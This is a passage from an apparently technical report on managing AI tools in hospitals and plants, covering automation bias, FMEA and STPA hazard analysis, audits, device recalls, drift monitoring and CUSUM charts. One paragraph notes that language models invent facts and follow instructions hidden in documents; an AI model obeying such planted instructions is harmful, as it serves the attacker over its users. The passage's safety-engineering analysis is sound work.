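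When radiologists record their own answer before seeing the software's, the main benefit may be a record of which answers they change. Suppose they change 60 right answers to wrong ones and 90 wrong answers to right ones in 1,000 cases. The tool has prevented a net 30 errors, and the hospital knows which 150 cases to examine. It could send all 150 to another radiologist, who would catch some of the 60 new errors. If the radiologists had seen the software's answer from the start, the hospital would not know which cases to send. But reading each case twice takes longer, which may use up much of the time the tool saves.

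The other radiologist should judge the case before seeing the tool's answer. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. Each person may assume that someone else has checked. In related research, people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission, but a duty to follow procedures did not have the same effect.

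According to Stein, aviation training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it, and it helps more when pilots experience deliberate automation failures instead of only hearing that failures are possible. A plant could stage such failures on its simulator by occasionally placing the crucial alarm far down the list without warning the crew.

A hospital can similarly insert test cases into ordinary work, such as old mammograms with known cancers that the software scored as low risk. Without test cases, it would learn very slowly how well readers catch the software's misses. If 9 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software misses 30% of those cancers, a reader who sees 5,000 women's mammograms a year will encounter about 14 such cases. Even 30 would give only a rough estimate, because a reader who caught 15 of them might have a true detection rate anywhere from 33% to 67%. The hospital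 would have to keep inserted cases rare, since people may look harder when they expect more problems. It would also have to remove them before anyone called a patient back.

Test cases measure how vigilant readers are, but they may also make readers more vigilant. A hospital could find out by inserting the cases for some readers and not others.

Working without the tool is the most direct way to preserve skill. Singh and colleagues mention institutions that keep some settings free of AI or require a minimum number of unaided cases before staff get access to it. Shell makes early-career employees frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Stein recommends periodic manual review exercises for nuclear regulators. None of these examples comes with a measured effect on skill, so we don't know how many sessions are enough. The 10% sample of easy cases suggested earlier for screening readers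 is far below Bauer's 92%, but Bauer's figure is too uncertain to rule the sample out.

Unaided work also lets a service find out whether skill is falling. Researchers could see the decline in colonoscopy only because the centres still performed some procedures without AI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a group of clinics would need about 825 unaided colonoscopies before the tool arrived and another 825 afterwards. Mammography needs far more, because cancers are rarer than adenomas. Detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 74% would take about 770 cancers in each period, or some 86,000 mammograms. A single hospital would have to pool its results with those of other hospitals or use test sets with many more cancers. It would also have to collect the first results before its radiologists start using the software.

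## Finding and recording the ways the tool fails

Staged failures and inserted test cases can only cover errors that somebody already knows about. Staff in hospitals and plants know from long experience that people tire, rush, skip steps and misread numbers, so they can often guess where to look for a colleague's mistakes. Software fails in less familiar ways. The X-ray classifier described earlier reported a normal chest when given an image of a foot, a mistake no radiologist would make.

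### The same error at every site

People's weaknesses also vary. A radiologist who tends to overlook faint tumours near the chest wall does so at one hospital, where a colleague with different habits may catch them. A version of the software with that weakness has it at every hospital that uses it. A different radiologist might also catch a missed tumour at the woman's next screening, but software that missed it because of how it looked will probably miss it again if it looks the same.

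A shared error can be too small to detect at any one site. Suppose a hospital expects 20 interval cancers a year and the software's weakness adds one. The annual count can vary by about 9 in either direction by chance, so 21 looks normal. Across a hundred such hospitals, the total would be 2,100 instead of 2,000, and chance would account for a difference of only about 88. The hospitals could find the problem by pooling their counts, provided they knew the expected number well. A shared error has the advantage that all the hospitals can guard against it once one has described it, whereas a service has to correct its readers' habits one person at a time.

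### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a method for anticipating failures. Military engineers were using it by the 1940s, and many radiotherapy departments now use it. The team first maps the whole process, including what people do before and after the tool runs, as *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* describes. For each step, the team then lists the ways it could fail, with their causes and effects.

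The team then scores each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, where 10 means that the failure would probably go unnoticed. Multiplying the three scores gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. The team adds safeguards, starting with the highest numbers, and repeats the analysis until it considers the remaining risk acceptable. These are four possible entries for the mammography and alarm tools, with invented scores:

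| Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammography: cancers get low scores | A new scanner produces different-looking images | One reader instead of two, so a miss is more likely | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | Test the software on known cancers from the new scanner |
| Mammography: a scan gets no score and drops off the reading list | Technical fault | Nobody reads the scan | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 | Count scans taken and scans read each day |
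| Alarms: the crucial alarm ranks 140th | The combination of alarms is absent from the development data | The engineer diagnoses the wrong fault | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | Flag unfamiliar combinations and show the unranked list |
| Alarms: the list updates a few seconds late | Slow network | The engineer briefly sees an old ranking | 3 | 4 | 3 | 36 | Show the time of the last update |

Pan and colleagues would add an observable signal for each failure. They also look for causes outside the model, such as a connected program that times out or an unclear rule about whom to call.

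Multiplying the scores is flawed because it can treat very different failures as equally urgent. In the table, losing a woman's scan scores 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 and a slow alarm list scores 3 × 4 × 3 = 36, although the first could leave a cancer untreated and the second usually causes a delay of a few seconds. Because the scores are ranks rather than quantities, doubling a frequency score can represent a tenfold increase, as it would if 2 meant once in 10,000 cases and 4 meant once in 1,000.

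In practice, too, failures that differ in severity can get the same overall score. In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, Rangel, Studinski and colleagues (2026) had nine physicists from different Ontario cancer centres score 63 ways in which radiotherapy could go wrong. Two of the failures tied at 72. In one, staff treat a patient with the wrong version of a plan, which greatly changes the dose and had a severity score of 9. In the other, parts of the treatment machine collide, which had a severity score below 8.

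Radiotherapy guidance deals with such ties by selecting every failure with a severity of at least 8, along with those whose products are in the top quarter. The car industry has replaced the product with a table called action priority, which gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. Rangel and colleagues prefer the table because it took less than half the time and its results don't shift when someone adds a failure to the list. The table selected 7 of the 63 failures, and the older rules selected 30, including those 7.

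However, action priority left out the wrong-plan failure and 15 others with a severity of 8 or 9. For this comparison, the researchers used the lowest frequency any of the nine physicists gave, so one optimistic physicist could lower a dangerous failure's priority. When they used everyone's most pessimistic scores, the table selected 38 failures instead of 7. For a new AI tool, whose failure frequencies are mostly guesses, it seems safer to keep the severity rule and require either a safeguard or a written reason for every entry that scores 8 or more.

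None of the three scores measures how many people one failure affects. Rangel and colleagues suggest adding a fourth that does, because a fault in a planning system or treatment machine can harm many patients before anyone notices. The case is even stronger when hundreds of sites use the same model.

### Failures in which nothing breaks

FMEA works well for parts and steps that can fail individually. In the early 2000s, the safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued that accidents in complex systems can also arise from interactions between parts that are all working correctly. She and John Thomas later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how such accidents could happen.

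Analysts using STPA begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injury, and the conditions that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, they ask whether it would be dangerous to omit it, take it at all, take it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Finally, they work out how each dangerous action could come about and write requirements to prevent it.

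At the chemical plant, one control action is isolating a pump. In each of these examples, the sensors, software and valves all do what their designers intended:

| Unsafe action | How it could happen |
|---|---|
| Nobody isolates the failed pump | Two engineers see the same ranked list, and each assumes the other is acting |
| An engineer isolates a healthy pump | The list reorders just as the engineer selects the top alarm |
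| An engineer isolates the pump too early | The list ranks the backup pump's "starting" message low because it is routine |
| An engineer isolates the pump too late | The tool waits 30 seconds for a stable ranking, and the engineer waits for the tool |
| The pump stays isolated too long | Its alarm has cleared and dropped off the list |

Analysts using FMEA on the ranking software could easily miss the second case, because the list is supposed to reorder when new alarms arrive. STPA would produce a requirement that the order not change while an engineer is selecting an alarm. For the people in the diagram, analysts also look for missing or delayed feedback, mistaken beliefs about how the system behaves, and errors in written procedures, according to *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026).

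*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems. One was a Dutch tool, still in development, that estimates a premature baby's risk of a blood infection before a doctor suspects one. The tool only advises the doctor, who makes the final decision. But if the hospital requires doctors to use it, the tool starts to constrain their decisions and effectively becomes a controller. A change in hospital policy can therefore create a new hazard without any change to the software. The paper also found that model developers often use data that another team collected earlier, with no feedback between the two teams, so a developer who notices odd values may have nobody to ask.

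These cases show that analysts can apply STPA to AI, but not that it prevents harm. One researcher did most of the analysis, and the study did not compare the results with an FMEA or with later incidents. The method also takes a lot of work. For a system that controls insulin doses, the researcher met monthly with specialists for eight months. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that STPA needs experts and that its main users are safety-critical industries such as aviation. A small hospital might reasonably limit the analysis to the two or three most dangerous actions.

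### Hazard analysis without a specification

Both methods require a description of what the tool should do. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, explains why this is a problem for AI. Engineers can specify that a valve must close above a certain pressure, then list the ways it might fail to close. But nobody can write down the right answer for every possible mammogram. If engineers could, Adelard argues, they could probably build the system without AI. In practice, the training examples become the specification, and they may not match what the designers meant. It is therefore often impossible to identify every failure in advance.

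A developer can still specify some things that must never happen. The alarm tool must never remove an alarm from the full list, and the mammography software must never score an image that doesn't show a breast. Engineers can test these rules, even though they don't define a good ranking or a correct score. Adelard also recommends analysing the whole system before analysing the AI component, and using guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other" to question each flow of information. For the alarm tool, the team would use "less" to ask what happens if half the alarms never arrive.

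### Searching for unknown failures

Other failures appear only when someone examines the tool's results. Reviewers usually start by calculating error rates separately for groups such as older patients, women with dense breasts or images from one type of scanner. Canadian researchers did this for DeepRV, software that uses X-ray video of the heart's arteries to estimate how well the right side of the heart is pumping. Its AUROC was 0.80 in the developers' own data and 0.75 in data from another hospital. Among patients whose heart attack began in the right coronary artery, it was 0.55, barely better than guessing. That artery supplies most of the right side of the heart, so the software did worst in a group where doctors have particular reason to want its estimate.

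Small groups give only rough estimates of sensitivity, and testing many groups turns up differences that are due to chance. With 20 independent groups and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly at the usual 5% level. A hospital should check a surprising result on new cases before it restricts the tool, unless the possible harm is too serious to allow a delay.

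A weakness can also lie in a group that nobody has labelled. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (2020). Suppose a tool looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Of 100 patients with a collapsed lung, 80 already have a drainage tube in the chest and 20 have not been treated yet. The tool finds 78 of the 80 and 8 of the 20. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but it finds only 40% of the untreated patients, who most need to be found. The tool may have learned to recognise the tube. Results by age and sex would not reveal this, because the data contain no label for the tube.

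Someone has to examine the errors to find such groups. A radiologist could go through the 14 missed cases, notice that 12 have no tube, label every image as having a tube or not, and recalculate the results. Software can help by grouping images with similar features, but a person has to decide what the images in a group have in common and whether it matters.

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) combines this kind of open-ended search with subgroup tests and adversarial tests, in which auditors deliberately try to make the tool fail. An auditor could take a recorded pump failure in which the alarm tool ranks the crucial alarm first, then freeze one sensor reading and run the tool again. If the alarm drops to 140th, the auditor has found a failure mode. Plant staff would then need to know how often that sensor freezes, since a tester with enough time can make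 almost any tool fail in ways that would never happen in use.

*Holding artificial intelligence to account* (The Lancet Digital Health, 2022) describes one such audit, in which Oakden-Rayner and other researchers found that software for detecting hip fractures repeatedly failed under certain conditions and lost sensitivity at the threshold its developers had chosen in advance. An audit that reports only the AUROC can miss such a loss, because the AUROC measures how well a tool ranks fractures above healthy hips. If every score at a new hospital is 0.1 lower, the ranking stays the same, but more fractures fall below the threshold.

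*The medical algorithmic audit* makes auditing a joint responsibility of developers and users. This makes sense because developers can retrain the model and users see the patients. But if nobody specifies who does what, each side may leave the work to the other. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says staff can use audit results to improve the technology or withdraw it. A hospital should therefore decide before the audit which results would lead it to stop using the tool.

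### Failures particular to language models

Language models can fail in ways that a mammography classifier can't. They can invent facts, build on false information in a user's question, or follow instructions hidden in a document. Rewording a request can change the answer, as the agent tests described earlier showed. Adelard says developers generally can't eliminate invented facts from language models, so the rest of the system has to catch them. The errors are hard to detect because wrong answers are as fluent as right ones.

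In *From model failure to system harm*, Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026) report that reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits (7.8%) at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. Of these recommendations, 67 appeared in the final records, so clinicians apparently let more than half through. But in 118 visits (8.0%), the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully removed. Counting only the harmful advice would make the tool look much worse than counting the removed risks as well.

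A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days and reported no serious adverse events related to the software. These results are reassuring, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. If about half the patients were in the group with the software, the rule for error-free tests gives an upper limit of roughly 1 serious event in 1,600 patients. The true limit is probably higher, because the trial assigned patients in clusters and patients within a cluster are not independent.

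Evidence of this kind is scarce. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 4,609 clinical studies of language models. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those were prospective randomised trials. An FMEA for a language model will therefore depend heavily on guesses about how often each failure occurs. A team should probably start with a high score for difficulty of detection.

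### A record that people can use

Someone who finds a failure needs to describe it precisely enough for others to recognise it. "May be less accurate in some conditions" is no help to an engineer during an emergency. A useful entry for the alarm tool might look like this, with invented details:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The cooling-water flow sensor freezes at its last reading |
| What goes wrong | The failed pump's alarm ranks below 100th |
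| Evidence | 14 of 20 simulated cases |
| How to recognise it | The flow reading has not changed for 60 seconds |
| What to do | Switch to the unranked list |
| Version and date | 3.2, tested in October |
| Person responsible | Instrument engineer, day shift |

Different people need different parts of a failure record. The engineer on duty needs to recognise the problem and know what to do, preferably from a message on the screen. The developer needs the trigger and version to reproduce the failure. The plant's safety team and other plants thinking of buying the tool need the evidence.

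*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes how PACS-AI makes such records compulsory. The software is free, lets hospitals run imaging models on their own computers, and has been installed at six Canadian institutions. Each model needs a label that states its intended use, the patients it suits, its performance overall and by subgroup, its calibration, its known failure modes and the date of its last revalidation. PACS-AI doesn't show clinicians the results of a model without a label.

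The team checked every model in its registry and found problems that a list of features would not have shown. One label named the wrong type of scan. Several models were missing the files that contain their trained values, and software for heart ultrasound lacked the component that identifies which view an image shows. None of the affected models had reached clinical display. The team also found that different versions of a standard programming library processed images differently, which changed the models' results. The team now ships each model with ten test examinations so a hospital can check that it gets the same results as the developers.

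Clinicians add to the record by rating results and choosing a reason when they reject one. At the Montreal Heart Institute, they rated 638 reports over 13 weeks and rejected 140. Their reasons were a missed finding (41), a disagreement about a measurement (33), unclear text (24), the wrong images or side of the body (19), slow results (14) and other problems (9). Fixed reasons let the developers distinguish a weak model from a badly worded report. The ratings don't measure how often the models are wrong, because they covered only 14.9% of the reports and clinicians were more likely to review cases that looked suspicious.

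PACS-AI's developers wrote this account, and they don't claim that the system improves patients' health. Only two models had completed testing in live use. But the rule that a model needs a label before it can show results takes little effort to adopt, and any hospital could have defects like those the team found. Public records give much less detail. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that the summaries published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reported potential health risks for only 6.1% of AI devices and included no bias assessment for 91.3%. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that fewer than a third of the devices' clinical studies included results by sex, and only a quarter addressed age groups.

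### Recalls and incident reports

Recalls of AI medical devices are uncommon. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) by August 2024, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, searched the FDA's recall database three months later and linked 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) to 182 recalls. Of these recalls, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors, and 79 came within a year of clearance.

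Among the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues most often found problems with how people used them, which affected 12 devices. Problems with running the software affected 11, and problems with the output affected 10. This supports analysing the whole system and not only the model, though the figures also include faults unrelated to AI. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products.

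Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Neither analysis can show that a clinical study would have prevented a recall, because companies that run such studies may also build better products.

Reports of individual incidents are harder to interpret. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports to the FDA about AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them. These counts don't show which devices are most dangerous, because nobody knows how often people used each one, and the manufacturers of those two products may have been more diligent about reporting.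 Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked the date. Two reports were classified as deaths, but neither contained information linking the death to the device.

Some reports therefore blame a device wrongly, but several kinds of AI failure never appear in the database. Doctors may just ignore a tool they find useless, and they have little reason to report it. Lee and colleagues could not count faults that manufacturers fixed in software updates without calling them recalls. Other errors become visible only across many cases. Babic and colleagues give the example of a tool that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease that only 30 of them have. The tool greatly overestimates the risk, but no single prediction proves it, because a patient with an 80% chance of having the disease may still be healthy. The FDA's rules cover deaths, serious injuries and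 malfunctions that could cause them, so this kind of error falls outside the reporting system.

Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers submit quarterly updates on changes in where and how people use their devices, along with performance checks. The updates would be more useful if they also included the number of cases each device had processed, because ten problem reports from 1,000 cases is a much higher rate than ten from a million.

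### Failures missing from the list

A list of known failures can lead engineers to trust a tool too much. An engineer who reads that the alarm tool fails when a flow sensor freezes may conclude that it is reliable whenever the sensor works. Adelard warns that it is difficult to be confident that any analysis of AI failures is complete, and Rangel and colleagues say that a list based on experts' suggestions may underrepresent failures nobody has recognised. There is good reason to distrust a list that claims to be complete, but even an incomplete list is useful, because an engineer without one would also trust the tool when the sensor freezes.

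A plant can estimate roughly how many failures its list leaves out by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's failures. If it also found half of all failures, there are about 30 in total, of which the two teams have found 25. The true total is probably higher, since both teams will tend to overlook the same obscure failures. The plant can also check whether each new incident was on the list the day before it happened, and should tell its engineers if, for example, only 3 of the last 10 were.

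Some safeguards don't depend on the list of known failures. Adelard describes systems that remain safe whatever the AI outputs, such as one where a physical stop prevents a valve from opening too far. A random number generator would be equally safe behind the same stop, so the plant would still have to show that the AI was worth using. The alarm tool can't meet this safety standard, because a bad ranking can lead an engineer to isolate the wrong pump. The plant can at least keep the unranked alarm list one click away.

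## Noticing when performance changes after deployment

Tests and failure lists describe a tool as it was when somebody checked it, but the hospital or plant that uses it keeps changing. Drift is a change over time in a tool's inputs, or in how those inputs relate to the right answer, that can lower the tool's performance. It can affect a tool even if its software never changes, and the tool often shows no sign of it.

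### Four kinds of change

The system's inputs can change after deployment. A laboratory that switches to a new test kit may get different readings from the same blood, and a new scanner may produce brighter images.

The outcome a tool predicts can become more or less common. Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, recorded the predictions of AI tools at four sites, including one in New York that predicts which patients will miss appointments. Patients normally missed 18.8% of appointments, but the rate rose by about 5.5 percentage points in severe weather. A tool that kept predicting the usual rate would underestimate missed appointments on those days, even if it still ranked patients equally well.

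The relation between the inputs and the right answer can change. Suppose a plant fits its pumps with bearings that normally run hotter. A temperature that used to signal trouble is now harmless, and the maintenance tool will raise false alarms until someone corrects it. The bad weather in New York probably changed this relation too, because the AUROC of the tool there fell by as much as 0.084 from its usual 0.646. Storms may keep people at home who would otherwise have come.

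Staff can also change how they work. In an intensive-care unit in Bern, the BEACON tool warns of circulatory failure, partly using blood tests. Noori and colleagues found that patients had a lactate test within four hours of an alarm 74% of the time, compared with 60% at other times. The alarms may have prompted the extra tests, or doctors may have noticed the same deterioration independently.

BEACON seems to use a recent test as a sign that staff are worried. Among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours, its risk score averaged 0.18 when the last test was under two hours old and 0.01 when it was over 22 hours old. If doctors came to rely on the tool and ordered fewer tests, it could give lower risk scores to patients who were getting worse.

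### A new test kit at Clalit

Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model with 48 inputs to predict which patients with chronic illnesses will need hospital care in the next year. Nurses contact those at highest risk more often. Clalit trained the model in 2020 on data from 2018 and 2019. One input is the patient's latest result for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that damaged tissue releases into the blood.

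In March 2023, Clalit switched to a new kit for this test. The recorded values shifted gradually, presumably because each patient's latest result changed only after another test. By mid-2023, software that monitored the model's inputs had detected the shift, and an investigation traced it to the kit.

Noori and colleagues simulated what would have happened without a correction. After 18 months, nearly 10% of patients would have had risk scores that were wrong by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than a full point. These errors are small, since a nurse would rarely treat a patient differently because the risk was 21% instead of 20%. The case shows that input monitoring can catch a real change within months, but not that it prevented harm. A change in a more important input could have mattered much more.

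A notice from the laboratory in March would have been even faster. Hospitals and plants can require staff to tell whoever monitors a tool before replacing a scanner, sensor or test kit.

### The Epic sepsis model

Monitoring for change won't help if a tool performs badly from its first day. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan.

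Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's documentation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. It raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Those figures imply that only about 12% of stays with an alert involved sepsis.

The study didn't show that the model had deteriorated. Part of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, which one of the researchers called imprecise in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor had already begun to treat. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction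 Model of Sepsis* reports that results elsewhere ranged from an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune on their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The second version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites.

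The new version is clearly better, but hospitals still need to check it locally. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set the alert threshold at 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected. Even at the right threshold, only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged had sepsis.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at the Michigan site. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there.

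In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic counted 95 healthcare organisations using the second version and more than 100 still using the original despite the study's findings.

### What each signal can reveal

A service can monitor what goes into a tool, what comes out, how staff respond and what eventually happens.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
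|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | At once | A new test kit, scanner or faulty sensor | A new relation between familiar inputs and the right answer |
| Outputs | At once | A sudden rise or fall in scores or alarms | Errors that leave the overall spread of scores unchanged |
| Overrides | Within minutes or days | Mistakes that staff recognise | Mistakes that staff accept |
| Confirmed outcomes | Days to years later | The tool's actual errors | Recent errors, and problems that treatment prevented |

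Input monitoring looks for changes across many cases, whereas the detectors described earlier look for single unusual ones. A reading that is 2% too high looks ordinary by itself, but 10,000 such readings are strong evidence of a change.

Output monitoring works better when each site has its own check. Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction*, simulated four hospitals that used the same model and added artificial drift to its predictions. A pooled check detected drift in 55% of the batches that contained it and raised false alarms on 7% of the others. Separate checks, which compared each hospital's new predictions with its own past ones, detected 86% but raised false alarms on 14%. The figures are rough because two of the hospitals had only 11 and 14 past predictions.

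Some systems combine several signals into one measure of drift. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes CheXstray, which combines scanner details, the tool's outputs and image features. A single measure is easier to watch, but when it rises, someone still has to find out which signal changed.

None of these checks measures accuracy. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a simulation in which the share of a classifier's alarms that were correct fell from 78% to below 70%. No monitor that worked without the true answers gave a reliable warning. A monitor that used the true answers detected the fall, but only after those answers arrived. When they were delayed by months or years, as is common in mental health, it gave no warning before the simulation ended.

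Data on overrides is available quickly but is easy to misread. At a hospital in Vietnam, Noori and colleagues tested a tool that warns when patients with tetanus are getting worse. The clinician who received the warnings was more likely to ignore them for the most severely ill patients, although those warnings were more often judged correct. The clinician may have already known that these patients were in danger. In the six hours before one patient's disease reached its most severe stage, the clinician dismissed or doubted five warnings, which a count of overrides would have recorded as the tool's mistakes.

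### Getting answers sooner

Confirming whether a breast screening result was correct can take years. The Swedish trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after screening, so a service that changes its scanners today would need two years to collect the same evidence about the new ones.

Checking a random sample is faster. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read some of the X-rays that software has cleared on its own. By the earlier rule, 3,000 cases with no errors would put the rate of visible misses below about 1 in 1,000. Radiologists checking 20 X-rays a day would need 150 days to read that many.

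A less laborious method takes the reference answers from existing records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with an imaging tool's predictions. This can cover every case, but the extracted diagnoses will include the radiologists' mistakes and the language model's. If the radiologists saw the tool's answer first, their reports may also repeat its errors.

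When a language model writes clinical notes, there may be no recorded outcome to check them against later, so some teams have another model grade the notes. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which such graders did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed.

The grader can change too. In one audit, rewriting only the grader's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79%. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians to review a random sample of the notes that the grader passed. Teams can also have the grader rescore a fixed set of notes that clinicians have already judged. Because those notes stay the same, a change in their scores means the grader has changed.

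### When treatment hides the right answer

Even confirmed outcomes can be misleading, because a good warning may prevent the event it predicts. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* calls a model whose warnings have this effect a "victim of its own success".

Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and misses 10 others who deteriorate. Its sensitivity is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and 40% of its alarms are right. If doctors treat the flagged patients and prevent 20 of them from deteriorating, the hospital will record only 20 correct alarms and 10 misses. The tool will appear to have a sensitivity of 67%, with only 20% of its alarms right.

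Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When a tool raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the records understated its sensitivity by about 40% and its share of correct alarms by about 65%. A hospital that relied on such figures might abandon an effective tool because its effect on treatment made it look inaccurate.

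One remedy is to hide the tool's output for randomly chosen patients and see what happens to them. This gives the clearest answer, but it is hard to defend once the tool has become part of normal care. Ansari and colleagues instead estimate how many bad outcomes the extra treatment prevented and add them back:

sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded bad outcomes + prevented bad outcomes).

In the example, that is 1 − 10/(30 + 20), or 80%. The method recovered the true figures in simulation, but it depends on a sound estimate of how well the treatment works. It also applies only to tools that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts.

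### A cumulative-sum chart

Once the correct answers are known, someone has to decide whether a run of errors is due to chance or a real change in performance. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart tracks a running score that rises with each error and falls slightly with each correct case.

Suppose a tool normally makes errors in 2% of cases, and the service wants to know if the rate doubles to 4%. The score after case *n* is

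*Sₙ* = max(0, *Sₙ₋₁* + *wₙ*).

The weight *w* is ln(0.04/0.02) = 0.693 for an error and ln(0.96/0.98) = −0.021 for a correct case. Each weight reflects how much better a 4% error rate explains the result than a 2% rate does. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't build up a negative score that would hide a later decline.

The service investigates when the score reaches 4. Six errors in a row would be enough, but errors usually arrive among many correct cases. At a 4% error rate, the average gain per case is

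0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = 0.0079,

so reaching 4 takes roughly 500 cases. The average is a little lower, about 410, mainly because the floor at zero cancels some of the falls.

A lower alarm level detects the change sooner but raises more false alarms while the error rate is still 2%:

| Alarm level | Average cases to detect a rise to 4% | Average cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 3,400 |
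| 4 | 410 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 540 | 29,000 |

Moving from level 3 to level 5 nearly doubles the delay but makes false alarms more than eight times rarer. The choice depends on how much harm a longer delay would do compared with more false alarms. A factory that can check a suspect camera in ten minutes can tolerate the false alarms at level 3. A hospital that would have to withdraw its software and call in extra radiologists after an alarm might prefer level 5, unless the software's errors are dangerous enough to justify more frequent disruption.

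The count includes only cases with known answers. A factory that has inspectors recheck 20 parts a day would need about 20 days to detect the change at level 4. If the answers take two years to arrive, the chart will show any change two years late.

Small samples can also trigger a chart's warning. In Bern, Noori and colleagues used a chart to track whether BEACON worked less well for one sex than the other. The charted value briefly rose to 0.231, above the warning limit of 0.225, then fell back. They attribute the spike to small groups of patients in some periods. The chart's baseline also came from only two 18-day periods, which is weak support for any limit.

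### Thousands of machines

False alarms add up when a company monitors many tools. Shell announced in 2022 that it was using AI to watch more than 10,000 pieces of equipment for early signs of failure. Suppose each had its own chart set to level 4 and engineers checked one prediction per machine per day. The charts would raise about one false alarm a day in total, even if none of the prediction models had gotten worse. At level 5, they would raise about one every three days.

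Predictive maintenance tools are also hard to evaluate, because an engineer who replaces a pump's bearing on a tool's advice prevents the failure that would have proved the tool right. But the engineer can check the old bearing for wear, so a plant that records the condition of the parts it removes can judge many of the tool's alarms within days. It still has to wait for breakdowns to learn which faults the tool missed.

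### Whether operators notice

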